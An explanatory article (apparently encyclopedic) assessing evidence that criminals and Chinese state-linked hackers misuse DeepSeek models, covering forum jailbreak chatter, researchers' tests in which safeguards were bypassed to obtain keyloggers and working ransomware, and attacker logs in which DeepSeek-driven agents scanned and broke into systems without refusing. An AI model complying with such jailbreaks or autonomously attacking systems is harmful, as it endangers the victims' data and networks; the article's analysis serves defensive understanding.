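# Reported criminal and malicious misuse of DeepSeek models

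## DeepSeek's models and what counts as evidence of misuse

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since early 2025, security firms have reported that criminals and state-linked hackers use its models to write malware, break into networks, send spam and attempt fraud. Some of these reports rest on a screenshot from a criminal forum, some on a researcher's lab test, and a few on records from an attacker's machine. How much outsiders can find out also depends on how DeepSeek distributes its models.

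### The company and its models

The company became famous in January 2025. It released its phone app on 15 January and its R1 model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). The free assistant quickly rose to the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025), a statement to a US House subcommittee.

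DeepSeek also released R1's weights for free. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Models released this way have "open weights". DeepSeek says it releases all its weights under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows people to modify and sell what they download.

As of late November 2026, the newest model on the release list is V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October. It updates V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released with open weights on 10 September. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (weights), and DeepSeek calls it the smallest of a new series. A larger model, V4.1 Pro, was still to come.

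### Two routes to misuse

A criminal who wants to use a DeepSeek model can go to the company's hosted service or can run the weights privately.

The hosted service runs on DeepSeek's servers, and people reach it through the website, the app or an API, which lets other programs send requests. The company's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, lists prompts, chat history, IP addresses, device identifiers and payment records among the data it collects. So if somebody asks the service for ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), DeepSeek could in principle find the request, tie it to an account and close that account. In its terms of use of March 2026, DeepSeek (2026) reserves the right to do all of this, and to filter and review what users do, bar people from registering again, keep records and report suspected crimes to the authorities.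 But signing up takes only an email address or an account with another service, so a banned user can probably come back under a new name.

A hosted service can also refuse harmful requests. Developers train their models to do this and put filters around them, and these measures are called safeguards. Every developer's safeguards sometimes fail. In an update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. Even when an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is called a jailbreak, the developer of a hosted model still has the log.

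Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine or a rented one sends DeepSeek nothing, so DeepSeek has no log of the use and no account to close. Its terms of use cover its services, but R1's licence lists no prohibited uses, as Stanford CRFM note. The downloaded weights keep the refusals learned in training, but someone who can modify the model can soon remove them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a critical commentary, calls such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models.

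The licence also lets other companies run DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. The hosting company, rather than DeepSeek, could then watch for abuse.

Even serious criminals may use DeepSeek's API rather than host the models themselves. The large models are hard to run. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, 552 billion parameters take up about 276 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Smaller versions of R1 fit on a good home computer, but they are weaker. The API is very cheap. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...* (Franzen, 2026) listed off-peak prices of $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input, $0.003 per million tokens of input the service has recently processed, and $0.60 per million tokens of output. The low price for repeated input matters for agent frameworks, programs that let a model run commands and use tools over many steps, because they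 keep sending the same material back to the model. Resending a billion tokens this way costs three dollars. An attacker who doesn't expect DeepSeek to monitor their use or report it has little reason to rent a server.

DeepSeek now treats the two routes as separate risks. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a risk-management policy. Liu (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese news report on the policy, that DeepSeek has less control over how people use the weights once they are released, and that the files do not include the safeguards that run on its servers. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that the company will therefore test without those safeguards any model it plans to release openly. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of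 control.

The requirements for release depend on how the model compares with others in each of those areas. If it is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must do further risk analysis and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the best models anywhere, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's teams and invites outside experts when necessary.

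This is a relative standard, so the threshold for extra review rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open model. The policy also came too late for the weights already released, which DeepSeek cannot recall. Every case of misuse from 2025, and nearly every case from 2026, involves a model that DeepSeek released before it published the policy.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about abuse

Several American developers publish accounts of how people abuse their services. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit, lists a run of such reports by OpenAI from February 2024 to October 2025, two by Anthropic in 2025 and one by Google in January 2025. Some name the hacking groups involved and describe what they tried to do. Anthropic also publishes totals: Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45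 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. (That figure covers every kind of policy violation, so it is not a count of criminals.)

DeepSeek does not appear to have published a comparable report on abuse or number of banned accounts. As of the end of 2025, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave the company a point for describing how it enforces its rules. It gave none for statistics on enforcement or for a policy on reporting misuse. Its reviewers found only a "report a vulnerability" button that leads to an email address. The press coverage of the December 2026 policy describes future releases and mentions no past incidents. DeepSeek discusses misuse in general terms in its explanation of how its models work, where it says that "the technology itself is neutral".

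The Future of Life Institute found no misuse reports from DeepSeek or xAI, and none from Meta about its most advanced models. For DeepSeek, the institute could list only duties under Chinese law, which requires generative AI providers to report illegal content and users' misuse to the authorities. DeepSeek may have reported many cases that way, but the public has not seen any such reports.

Counts of reported misuse are hard to compare between companies. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. It could do so because the hackers had worked on its platform, where its staff look for abuse. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. A developer that searches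 for abuse and publishes what it finds will have more known cases than one that stays quiet. A shorter list of known cases for DeepSeek than for Claude or ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that criminals prefer Claude or ChatGPT to DeepSeek.

### The kinds of evidence

Without DeepSeek's own records, outsiders have to work from what attackers, victims and other companies leave behind.

Criminals' own statements are the easiest evidence to find, and Check Point's post of February 2025, one of the earliest reports, relied on them. Forum posts and leaked chats can show that criminals are interested in DeepSeek, what they hope to get from it and which jailbreaks they swap, but not that the resulting code worked or that anyone used it on a victim. People on these forums also boast, and some of them are selling something. Leaked private chats are somewhat better evidence than public posts, since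 the writers weren't advertising.

Researchers test a model by asking it for something harmful and recording whether it complies. This can show what the model can and will produce, but not whether a criminal has ever used it that way. The result also holds only for the version tested and the way the tester accessed it, so a trial of R1 through the app in early 2025 tells one little about V4.1 Flash running on a private server. Commentary on DeepSeek often relies on this sort of evidence. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an opinion piece from another Washington think tank, argues that the company gives up security for speed and so increases its model's "potential for misuse". That may well be right, but it isn't evidence that anyone has misused the model.

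Malicious files are more direct evidence of real attacks. Analysts can take a file apart to establish what it does, and if they found it on a victim's computer, they know that someone deployed it. Model attribution, the judgement that a particular AI model produced a given text, file or action, is harder. Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, so its code may contain the model's name or the address it contacts. Far more often, analysts have only stylistic clues, such as tidy comments explaining every line, and many models write that way. Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek has disclosed no method for recognising its models' output.

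Logs from attackers' machines are the best evidence of what a model did. Intruders sometimes leave their own servers open, and researchers can then read the intruders' instructions, the model's replies and the commands that followed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered logs of this kind. Such logs can link a named model to a particular operation, often step by step, but they can't show how common these operations are, and they probably over-represent attackers careless enough to leave their servers open.

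The model name in a log may be wrong. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send all API requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was released. A log from October 2026 could therefore list V4 Pro for a request that V4.1 Flash processed.

The last source is other AI companies' reports on their own users' accounts. OpenAI, for instance, can read what a banned user typed into ChatGPT, and if that user mentioned DeepSeek or pasted in its output, OpenAI learns something about a competitor's model. This can show that a known group used several models side by side, but the reporting company can't see what the group did inside DeepSeek. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't check the underlying conversations.

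### Malware that only borrows the name

Much of what the press has called DeepSeek malware has no known connection to the models. In early 2025, millions of people were looking for a product they had just heard of, and criminals used its name to lure them.

Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, reported one such case within weeks of R1's release. On 29 January 2025 someone uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to the Python Package Index, the public library from which programmers download add-ons for Python. Both were infostealers, a type of malware that collects passwords and other personal data, and were disguised as tools for connecting to DeepSeek. They gathered details of the victim's computer and its environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The index's administrators removed the packages quickly, after a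 little over 200 downloads.

The firm also noticed that comments in the code looked like the work of an AI assistant, but it could not tell which one. The case is therefore evidence that a criminal used DeepSeek's name, and perhaps that they also used a language model, but not that the model was DeepSeek's.

Kaspersky, another Russian firm, described a more elaborate scheme in June 2025. People who searched Google for DeepSeek R1 saw an advertisement for a site that imitated the company's own. The site's installer offered genuine software for running language models locally, but it also secretly installed a program that Kaspersky named BrowserVenom. This program sent the victim's web traffic through a server the attackers controlled, where they could read it. Kaspersky found infections in Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, India, Nepal, South Africa and Egypt. The victims were trying to run a DeepSeek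 model on their own computers, but the attackers did not need to use one to carry out the scheme.

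## Criminals' forum posts and leaked chats

Check Point, an Israeli security software company, published its short post about criminal forums in February 2025, within three weeks of R1's release.

### Check Point's post of February 2025

Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* opens with the broad claim that criminals were "quickly shifting from ChatGPT" to DeepSeek and to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then gives four examples, only three of which involve DeepSeek.

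In the most serious example, Check Point wrote that attackers had reportedly used Qwen to create infostealers. It did not mention DeepSeek there.

Check Point published a screenshot of criminals sharing prompts for jailbreaking DeepSeek. This is good evidence that some forum users wanted to misuse the model. But it fits poorly with Check Point's statement that the new models "appear to offer little resistance to misuse", because users only need a jailbreak if the model refuses some requests. Perhaps DeepSeek refused at first and gave in easily, but the screenshot doesn't show how often the prompts worked.

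Check Point also found several discussions about using DeepSeek to get around banks' anti-fraud checks, and wrote that these indicated "the potential for significant financial theft". It did not name any bank, any customer who had lost money or any technique that had succeeded.

In the last example, criminals were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix and improve scripts for sending mass spam. This is ordinary programming help, so it is the most believable of the DeepSeek claims, but it's impossible to tell what DeepSeek contributed. It is also a poor example of a shift away from ChatGPT, since the spammers were still using it.

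The evidence for these claims is screenshots and short summaries. Check Point reported no victims, no losses and no malware written by DeepSeek. It had better evidence about FunkSec, a ransomware operation whose developer had limited technical skill and relied partly on AI. "We tested the ransomware and it works", Sergey Shykevich, who manages Check Point's threat intelligence group, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*, but he described no such test of anything made with DeepSeek.

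### How the press reported it

Several news sites failed to distinguish between the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. On 7 February, CyberMaterial reported in *Hackers Exploit DeepSeek and Qwen AI Models* (2025) that hackers had started using both "to create advanced malware". Check Point had given one example of malware, which it linked only to Qwen and did not call advanced. GBHackers also linked both models to malware in the headline of *Hackers Exploit DeepSeek & Qwen AI Models for Malware Development* (2025), and called them "a preferred choice" over ChatGPT. Candid.Technology presented the forum talk about banks as fact, writing that "attackers use DeepSeek to circumvent banking security protocols".

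Check Point was partly to blame for the confusion. On 10 February, Check Point Research published a weekly summary that listed infostealers, anti-fraud evasion and spam together as things criminals had used "AI models like DeepSeek and Qwen" to help with. A journalist who read only that summary could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek had helped to write an infostealer.

Shykevich was more careful, telling Infosecurity Magazine that criminals were "rushing" to test the newest Chinese models but seemed to be "experimenting with the most" with Qwen, which got less media attention than DeepSeek. He too linked the infostealer to Qwen, and he added that most language models were "not great for malware development" at the time. Qwen was therefore probably the Chinese model that criminals tried most in early 2025.

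Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) includes a post by a forum user who had got past DeepSeek's safeguards and obtained code for stealing passwords. DeepSeek therefore probably wrote such code for at least one criminal. But the evidence is a forum post, and Check Point Research did not report that the code worked or that anyone had used it on a victim.

### Whether criminals left ChatGPT

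In the same report, Check Point Research wrote that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were still the most popular models among cybercriminals, which undermines the claim that criminals were abandoning ChatGPT. It also wrote that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude were gaining quickly, and described DeepSeek and Qwen as newcomers that were changing the landscape because they had free tiers and few restrictions. Check Point gave no figures for this ranking, so the ranking is best read as an expert's impression.

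The trade in stolen AI accounts only weakly supports the ranking. The forum listings in the report offer ChatGPT logins and OpenAI keys, and one user gave away 400 ChatGPT accounts. But DeepSeek accounts may be less worth stealing because the service is so cheap.

Criminals also sell "dark" models, which they advertise as chatbots without restrictions. In a blog post about the report, Check Point wrote that people make them by jailbreaking mainstream systems or by "modifying open-source models like DeepSeek". The report's passage on dark models mentions modified open models but doesn't name DeepSeek. It traces the best-known product, WormGPT, to a jailbroken ChatGPT.

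By 2026 Check Point had seen much more criminal use of AI. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers still most often used mainstream commercial models, through their own accounts or stolen ones. Running a downloaded model themselves remained "more aspirational than practical", and attackers who had tried it complained of worse results, more mistakes and expensive hardware. Some of those complaints appear in the company's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). Forum users estimated that a good private setup would cost $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of hacking tools concluded that local models were "more of a burden than something productive".

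If Check Point is right, most criminals who use DeepSeek's models go through a hosted service, which could still block them. This matters because DeepSeek's open weights are a major concern for its critics. But the evidence could easily miss criminals who self-host successfully, since they have little reason to complain on a forum and no AI company can see what they do.

The real attacks described in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) also ran mainly on American models. One attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help break into nine Mexican government agencies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The operator of Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, used Claude. EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, used Meta's Llama models and a small OpenAI model. DeepSeek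 appears in these cases only as one of several AI companies whose customers' access keys Bissa Scanner collected.

Investigators reconstructed the Mexican and Bissa cases from the attackers' own servers, so Claude's prominence in them isn't just a result of Anthropic publishing more about abuse than DeepSeek does. Three cases can't establish market shares, but together with the 2025 ranking they suggest that criminals added DeepSeek to their tools rather than switching to it.

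### The limits of forum evidence

Check Point Research's 2025 report gives an example of criminals exaggerating their use of AI. The makers of Rhadamanthys, an infostealer, advertised AI-powered text recognition, but analysts found that the feature used older machine-learning techniques typical of ordinary text-scanning software.

Forums also give a skewed sample of criminals. Check Point Research wrote in its January-February digest that most forum users ask a chatbot for malware as if they were typing into a search engine, and that more capable attackers "leave far fewer traces in open forums". Its main example was VoidLink, a sophisticated framework for attacking Linux systems. Check Point's analysts first thought a team had built VoidLink over several months. Then they found planning files that the developer had accidentally exposed, which showed that one person had built it in under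 a week with a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance. A skilled programmer could use DeepSeek just as heavily without mentioning it on a forum.

Check Point also has a commercial motive. Its February 2025 post ends by urging organisations to adopt "proactive defenses", which the company sells. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that security firms have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". These incentives are a reason to trust Check Point's particular examples more than the general statements around them. They don't make its screenshots false, and the company has published plenty of evidence that complicates its own early claim.

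Hughes and his co-authors work at universities in Cambridge, Edinburgh and Glasgow and have no security products to sell, which makes their study a useful check. They used an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning more than 15 years, and found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed, and most of the people who benefited could already program. AI mainly affected businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud, and some romance scams. This suggests that Check Point's spam example is more typical than its infostealer example. But the study leaves out organised crime groups and state hackers, so it too could miss the most capable users.

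### The Gentlemen

In May 2026, someone leaked part of the internal chats of The Gentlemen, a Russian-speaking ransomware group that appeared in mid-2025. The group supplies ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep 90% of the ransom. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports about 332 victims on the group's website for 2026 up to May, the second-highest total among groups that publish their victims' names.

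The group's administrator, who calls himself zeta88, told colleagues that he found DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and "Emi" the most effective models for his purposes. According to Check Point Research, he meant mainly coding help and technical questions. (Kimi is another Chinese model. "Emi" is probably Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, which appears in the list of models in KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), another security firm's reading of the chats.)

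The published analyses give no more detail than that about DeepSeek. zeta88 wrote that he had built the group's administration panel in three days with AI, and warned that you still need to understand what you are doing. But Check Point Research doesn't identify the model he used, and the panel is software for managing the operation, not the program that locks victims' files. *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group by the British security firm Sophos, concludes that the chats point to possible use of AI, "particularly DeepSeek, although exactly how is unclear".

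Ransom-ISAC, a network of ransomware researchers, analyzed 3,366 leaked messages in *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) and found no evidence of AI-generated malware. It did find other uses of AI. For example, zeta88 recommended GPT and Claude for writing to victims during ransom negotiations, and someone had made the group's logo with ChatGPT. Another member complained that the AI's technical advice was worthless. Ransom-ISAC's account of the group's AI use doesn't mention DeepSeek, perhaps because its copy of the leak lacked several channels that Check Point Research says it saw.

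Members also discussed running an uncensored model privately to search through stolen data. One recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 altered to never refuse requests. Another thought a private model could do the job but admitted, "I have no idea how to do that". Check Point Research judged that the plan remained theoretical.

Check Point's later summaries go further than its original analysis. In the AI Security Report 2026, Check Point Research wrote that the group preferred "less-restricted Chinese commercial AI tools", including DeepSeek, and that its real question was which commercial tool had the weakest guardrails. That may be true, but in the original analysis zeta88 calls the Chinese models effective, and the praise for a lack of restrictions comes from another member and is about the altered Qwen. In a blog post for business readers, Check Point wrote that the group used DeepSeek and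 Qwen "to accelerate ransomware development", and ended by recommending two of its own products. DeepSeek could have helped write the ransomware, but neither Check Point Research's analysis nor the other three identify any part that it wrote.

The number of victims also doesn't measure what DeepSeek contributed. Sophos reports that the group listed fewer than 20 victims a month in late 2025 and more than 75 a month on average at the start of 2026. It takes the increase as a sign that many affiliates had joined. The attackers usually got in through poorly secured firewalls and remote-access devices or with stolen passwords, and criminals used these methods long before they had chatbots.

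Still, the chats are the best evidence from criminals' own words that a serious attacker found DeepSeek useful. zeta88 does seem to boast in private. For instance, Ransom-ISAC doubts his claim to have cashed out what appears to be about 800 bitcoin. But he was advising people he worked with, and he had little to gain from exaggerating how much he liked a chatbot. The group never got as far as running its own models, so he probably used DeepSeek through a hosted service.

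## Malicious files, tests and attackers' logs

zeta88 of The Gentlemen recommended DeepSeek to his colleagues, but nobody has identified any code it wrote for him. Other researchers have looked for harder evidence, first by testing the models, then by collecting files the models seem to have written, and in 2026 by reading attackers' logs.

### Tenable's test of R1

Tenable's *DeepSeek Deep Dive* (2025) describes a March 2025 test in which researchers at Tenable, an American security company, asked R1 for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) and simple ransomware. R1 refused at first, but the researchers found its safeguards trivial to bypass. The keylogger it then wrote had four errors that kept it from working. R1 couldn't correct them, so the researchers did. They also had to edit every ransomware sample by hand, and got only a few to run.

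Tenable concluded that R1 gave malware writers a useful start, but that they would need to prompt it further and debug its code. It thought R1 could quickly teach a beginner the relevant techniques and search terms, and it expected criminals to use DeepSeek to write more malware. That may be right, but the testers were security professionals who could repair the code, and a beginner would probably have got stuck on the errors.

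### Check Point's collection of files

In July 2026, Check Point published a study of code that people had apparently made with DeepSeek. *Browser-Only Ransomware* (Bukhteyev, 2026) reported that the company had analysed nearly 3,000 files "attributed to DeepSeek" and classed 1,383 of them as malicious or dangerous. The files came from a year of "public telemetry", which the study doesn't describe further. Check Point counted a file as malicious or dangerous if VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, detected it, or if an analysis of its source code found something harmful.

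The study doesn't explain how Check Point decided that DeepSeek had written the files, so other models may have written some of them.

Just under half of the files were malicious or dangerous, but this is not the rate at which people misuse DeepSeek. Most code that people write with a chatbot stays on their own computers or in their employer's systems, where a security company is unlikely to see it. Suspicious files are much more likely to end up in a collection like Check Point's. "Dangerous" is also a broad category that could include a security tester's script or a student's experiment. The study gives no number of victims or attacks, so the 1,383 files are best read as evidence that people have probably made a fair amount of harmful code with DeepSeek.

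The file that most interested Check Point was a web application disguised as a tool for improving profile pictures. It was meant to steal a visitor's data, lock their files and demand Bitcoin. Most of its advertised features couldn't work, because browsers don't give web pages that much control over a computer, and Bukhteyev describes much of it as an AI hallucination. The part that dealt with the visitor's files relied on a real browser feature, but the ransomware design was incomplete, and Check Point had not seen the technique in real attacks. Academics had already studied the same risk in 2023.

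Check Point then tested whether DeepSeek V4 could produce working ransomware. V4 consistently refused direct requests, but the researchers eventually obtained a working version. In similar tests, ChatGPT and Claude either refused or wrote limited versions that couldn't do the same harm. Bukhteyev adds that a user with more technical knowledge could get the same result from those models. This is a worse result for DeepSeek than Tenable's because the malware worked, although it was again researchers who obtained it.

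The headline of TechRadar's *DeepSeek accidentally built a working ransomware strain, experts note* suggests malware in circulation, but the article says that the original file was incomplete. Check Point made the working versions. The OECD's database of AI harms lists the case as *AI-Generated In-Browser Ransomware Technique Emerges via DeepSeek* and labels it an "AI incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that harm had already happened. The OECD marks this reasoning as AI-generated and says that the database doesn't represent its official views. Since nobody has named a victim, "hazard" would have been the better label.

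Check Point's own staff may have contributed to the mistake. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads its malware analysis team, told TechRadar that the company had seen "evidence of actual threat actors attempting this attack", and the OECD entry relies on a very similar claim. Neto may have meant whoever asked for the original file, but an attempt to write ransomware doesn't show that anybody's photos were attacked.

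### The server an attacker's agent exposed

A Unit 42 report published on 30 July 2026 has much better evidence of what DeepSeek did for an attacker. The attacker used Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, with DeepSeek as the model that made the decisions, and sent the agent instructions through Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 found configuration files, access keys, lists of targets and logs of the agent's sessions.

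Unit 42 describes the attacker as a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, in southern China, who calls himself a security researcher. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the researchers believed he worked independently and had no link to a state.

The most detailed log comes from a single session on 7 May 2026. DeepSeek first looked for systems running Langflow, a program with a known security flaw. It found 84, but only one seemed vulnerable, and the attack on that one failed because of how its owner had set it up. DeepSeek then dropped Langflow as not worth more effort, compared ten families of products by popularity and publicly available attack code, and chose n8n, a program for automating routine work.

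A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100 of these and probed about 40. Most of them didn't respond. Three were running vulnerable versions, and DeepSeek tried and failed to break into them. On the most promising one, every page the attack could have used required a login. DeepSeek then scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems and found no way into those either, and the recovered log ends there.

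Unit 42 attributes the harm the attacker did to his manual work. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix network product, and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming tool. He also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia. He tried to break into more than 460 targets in total, some by hand and some through the agent. The number of victims may be higher, because he had deleted a file listing the targets of another batch of attacks.

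DeepSeek may have helped with the manual attacks indirectly. The attacker maintained a program that collected announcements of new security flaws, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent him alerts. Unit 42 doesn't report that any of the successful attacks began with such an alert. He also appears to have used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the folders where he developed his attack tools. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and his successful campaigns "notable", but it recovered no Codex chats and could not verify what Codex did. Codex may therefore have contributed more to the confirmed harm than DeepSeek did.

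Some of Unit 42's conclusions go further than the logs support. It says that DeepSeek did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting work in minutes. This seems exaggerated, because an ordinary scanning script can also check 40 addresses in minutes, and the attacker used his own scripts in his manual campaigns. It is more unusual that DeepSeek switched from one product to another, apparently without being told to. But Unit 42 says it could not recover any instructions from the attacker after the first one, so he may have given more.

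Unit 42 also argues that the attacks narrowly failed, because only the targets' settings stopped them. But the setting that worked, a required login, is one of the most common defences. Still, the failed session is weak evidence about the n8n systems that DeepSeek never tried. Even if the 100 targets had been a random sample and had all responded, about 3% of the Chinese systems, or some 750, could have been open to the attack without DeepSeek happening to find one.

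### Why the attacker chose DeepSeek

The configuration files show that the attacker connected directly to DeepSeek's API, so the open weights don't seem to have mattered. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed his account, but Unit 42's report doesn't indicate whether the company noticed them.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after continued attempts its systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI. OpenAI was describing its own product, and it didn't say how much the user had managed to do before it disabled the account.

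Unit 42 infers that the attacker picked DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model available, and that the Western companies' controls had probably limited what he could do with their models. OpenAI's statement supports this for OpenAI's models. The logs don't support it for Claude. His ten logged Claude Code entries were connection tests, checks of which model was running and one request to install software, so he doesn't appear to have asked Claude for anything it would refuse. His copy of Hermes Agent also included a jailbreaking tool, and if he needed it, DeepSeek was less permissive than Unit 42 suggests.

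The attacker may also have had simpler reasons for choosing DeepSeek. It is cheap, and people in China can use it directly, whereas he reached Claude and Codex through an intermediary. Unit 42 thinks he did so to be harder to trace, but he may also have had trouble getting access any other way. Weak safeguards were probably part of the attraction, but the logs don't record his reasons.

Another attacker also combined these tools. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (October 2026), indexed under both DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, describes an attacker who got past AI safety controls to coordinate the theft of login details, plan telephone fraud and copy databases.

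### TeamT5 on Chinese state hackers

In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 claimed to have obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. Bloomberg reported the claim, and other outlets republished the story, including NDTV as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

The story gives three examples. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code for exploiting security flaws. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely DeepSeek". TeamT5 acknowledged that it couldn't always tell which model a group had used.

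If TeamT5 has described the logs accurately, they are better evidence than anything from a forum, and they concern more dangerous people than the man in Zhuhai. But outsiders can't check them as they can Unit 42's account, which sets out a session step by step. Bloomberg reviewed the screenshots behind another claim in the same story, about a hacking-software company that used ChatGPT, but the story doesn't mention a similar review of TeamT5's logs. The examples are also modest. Mapping a company's domains is routine preparation for an attack, and the story doesn't say whether Grimfengxi's code worked or whether Huapi got into the email system.

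TeamT5 claims that state-affiliated groups "more than doubled" their attacks after they began using AI. The story doesn't give any dates or the number of attacks before and after. The count might have risen because the groups hired more people or received more orders from the government, or because TeamT5 got better at spotting their attacks. The story also doesn't compare groups that adopted AI with groups that didn't, which would help show whether AI caused the increase. And because the groups used a mix of models, nobody could say how much of an AI-driven increase was due to DeepSeek.

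Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers" and said it was fairly powerful with very low guardrails. The firm's researchers also mentioned its low running costs. They said they had not yet seen an incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. Li said hackers still wanted Western models but found them harder to misuse, though NDTV reports that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

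### Break-ins with Cairn

Later reports connect DeepSeek more closely to successful break-ins. They concern Cairn, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

Criminals and spies have also used Cairn. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study for the security company NorForge, identified more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably connected with malicious activity. It also found many apparently legitimate tests, so a Cairn log isn't proof of a crime. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three threat actors were using Cairn to steal money and to keep access to systems they had broken into. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reported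 that the attackers had used DeepSeek and Claude Code in a mass hacking campaign that hit 1,200 sites in four countries and breached more than 100 companies. Because they used both models, these totals can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

Unit 42 published the most detailed case on 12 November in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Zorz (2026) summarises the findings in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at ten of them. Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China, and thinks that one person or a small team ran all the operations. The case gives some support to TeamT5's claim that state-linked hackers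 use DeepSeek.

Twelve of the 25 operations ran on DeepSeek models, eight on V4 Flash and four on the larger V4 Pro. The other 13 ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The attackers seem to have compared the models, and they switched to V4 Pro for some targets that had withstood V4 Flash. Neither the DeepSeek models nor GLM refused to take part.

The framework logged access to more than a million members' records at an American teachers' union. The attackers obtained dozens of working logins at an industry standards body and overwrote a document that was being voted on. They also created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company.

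Zorz doesn't divide the ten breaches between the models, and Unit 42 may not be able to. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). All ten breaches could have come from the 13 operations that used GLM. But the attackers probably used DeepSeek's models in at least one breach, though this isn't proven. It would be surprising if all 12 DeepSeek operations had failed, particularly as the attackers kept going back to those models.

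These attackers got much further than the man in Zhuhai had in May, but the models had some human help. For one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, someone had already given the agent shared passwords and network addresses. Most operations needed far less from the attackers, who often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The operations then ran for 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and old, published flaws. In Unit 42's view, AI let the attackers try more targets and cover them more thoroughly, but it didn't make the attacks more sophisticated.

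## Evidence of use in scams and influence operations

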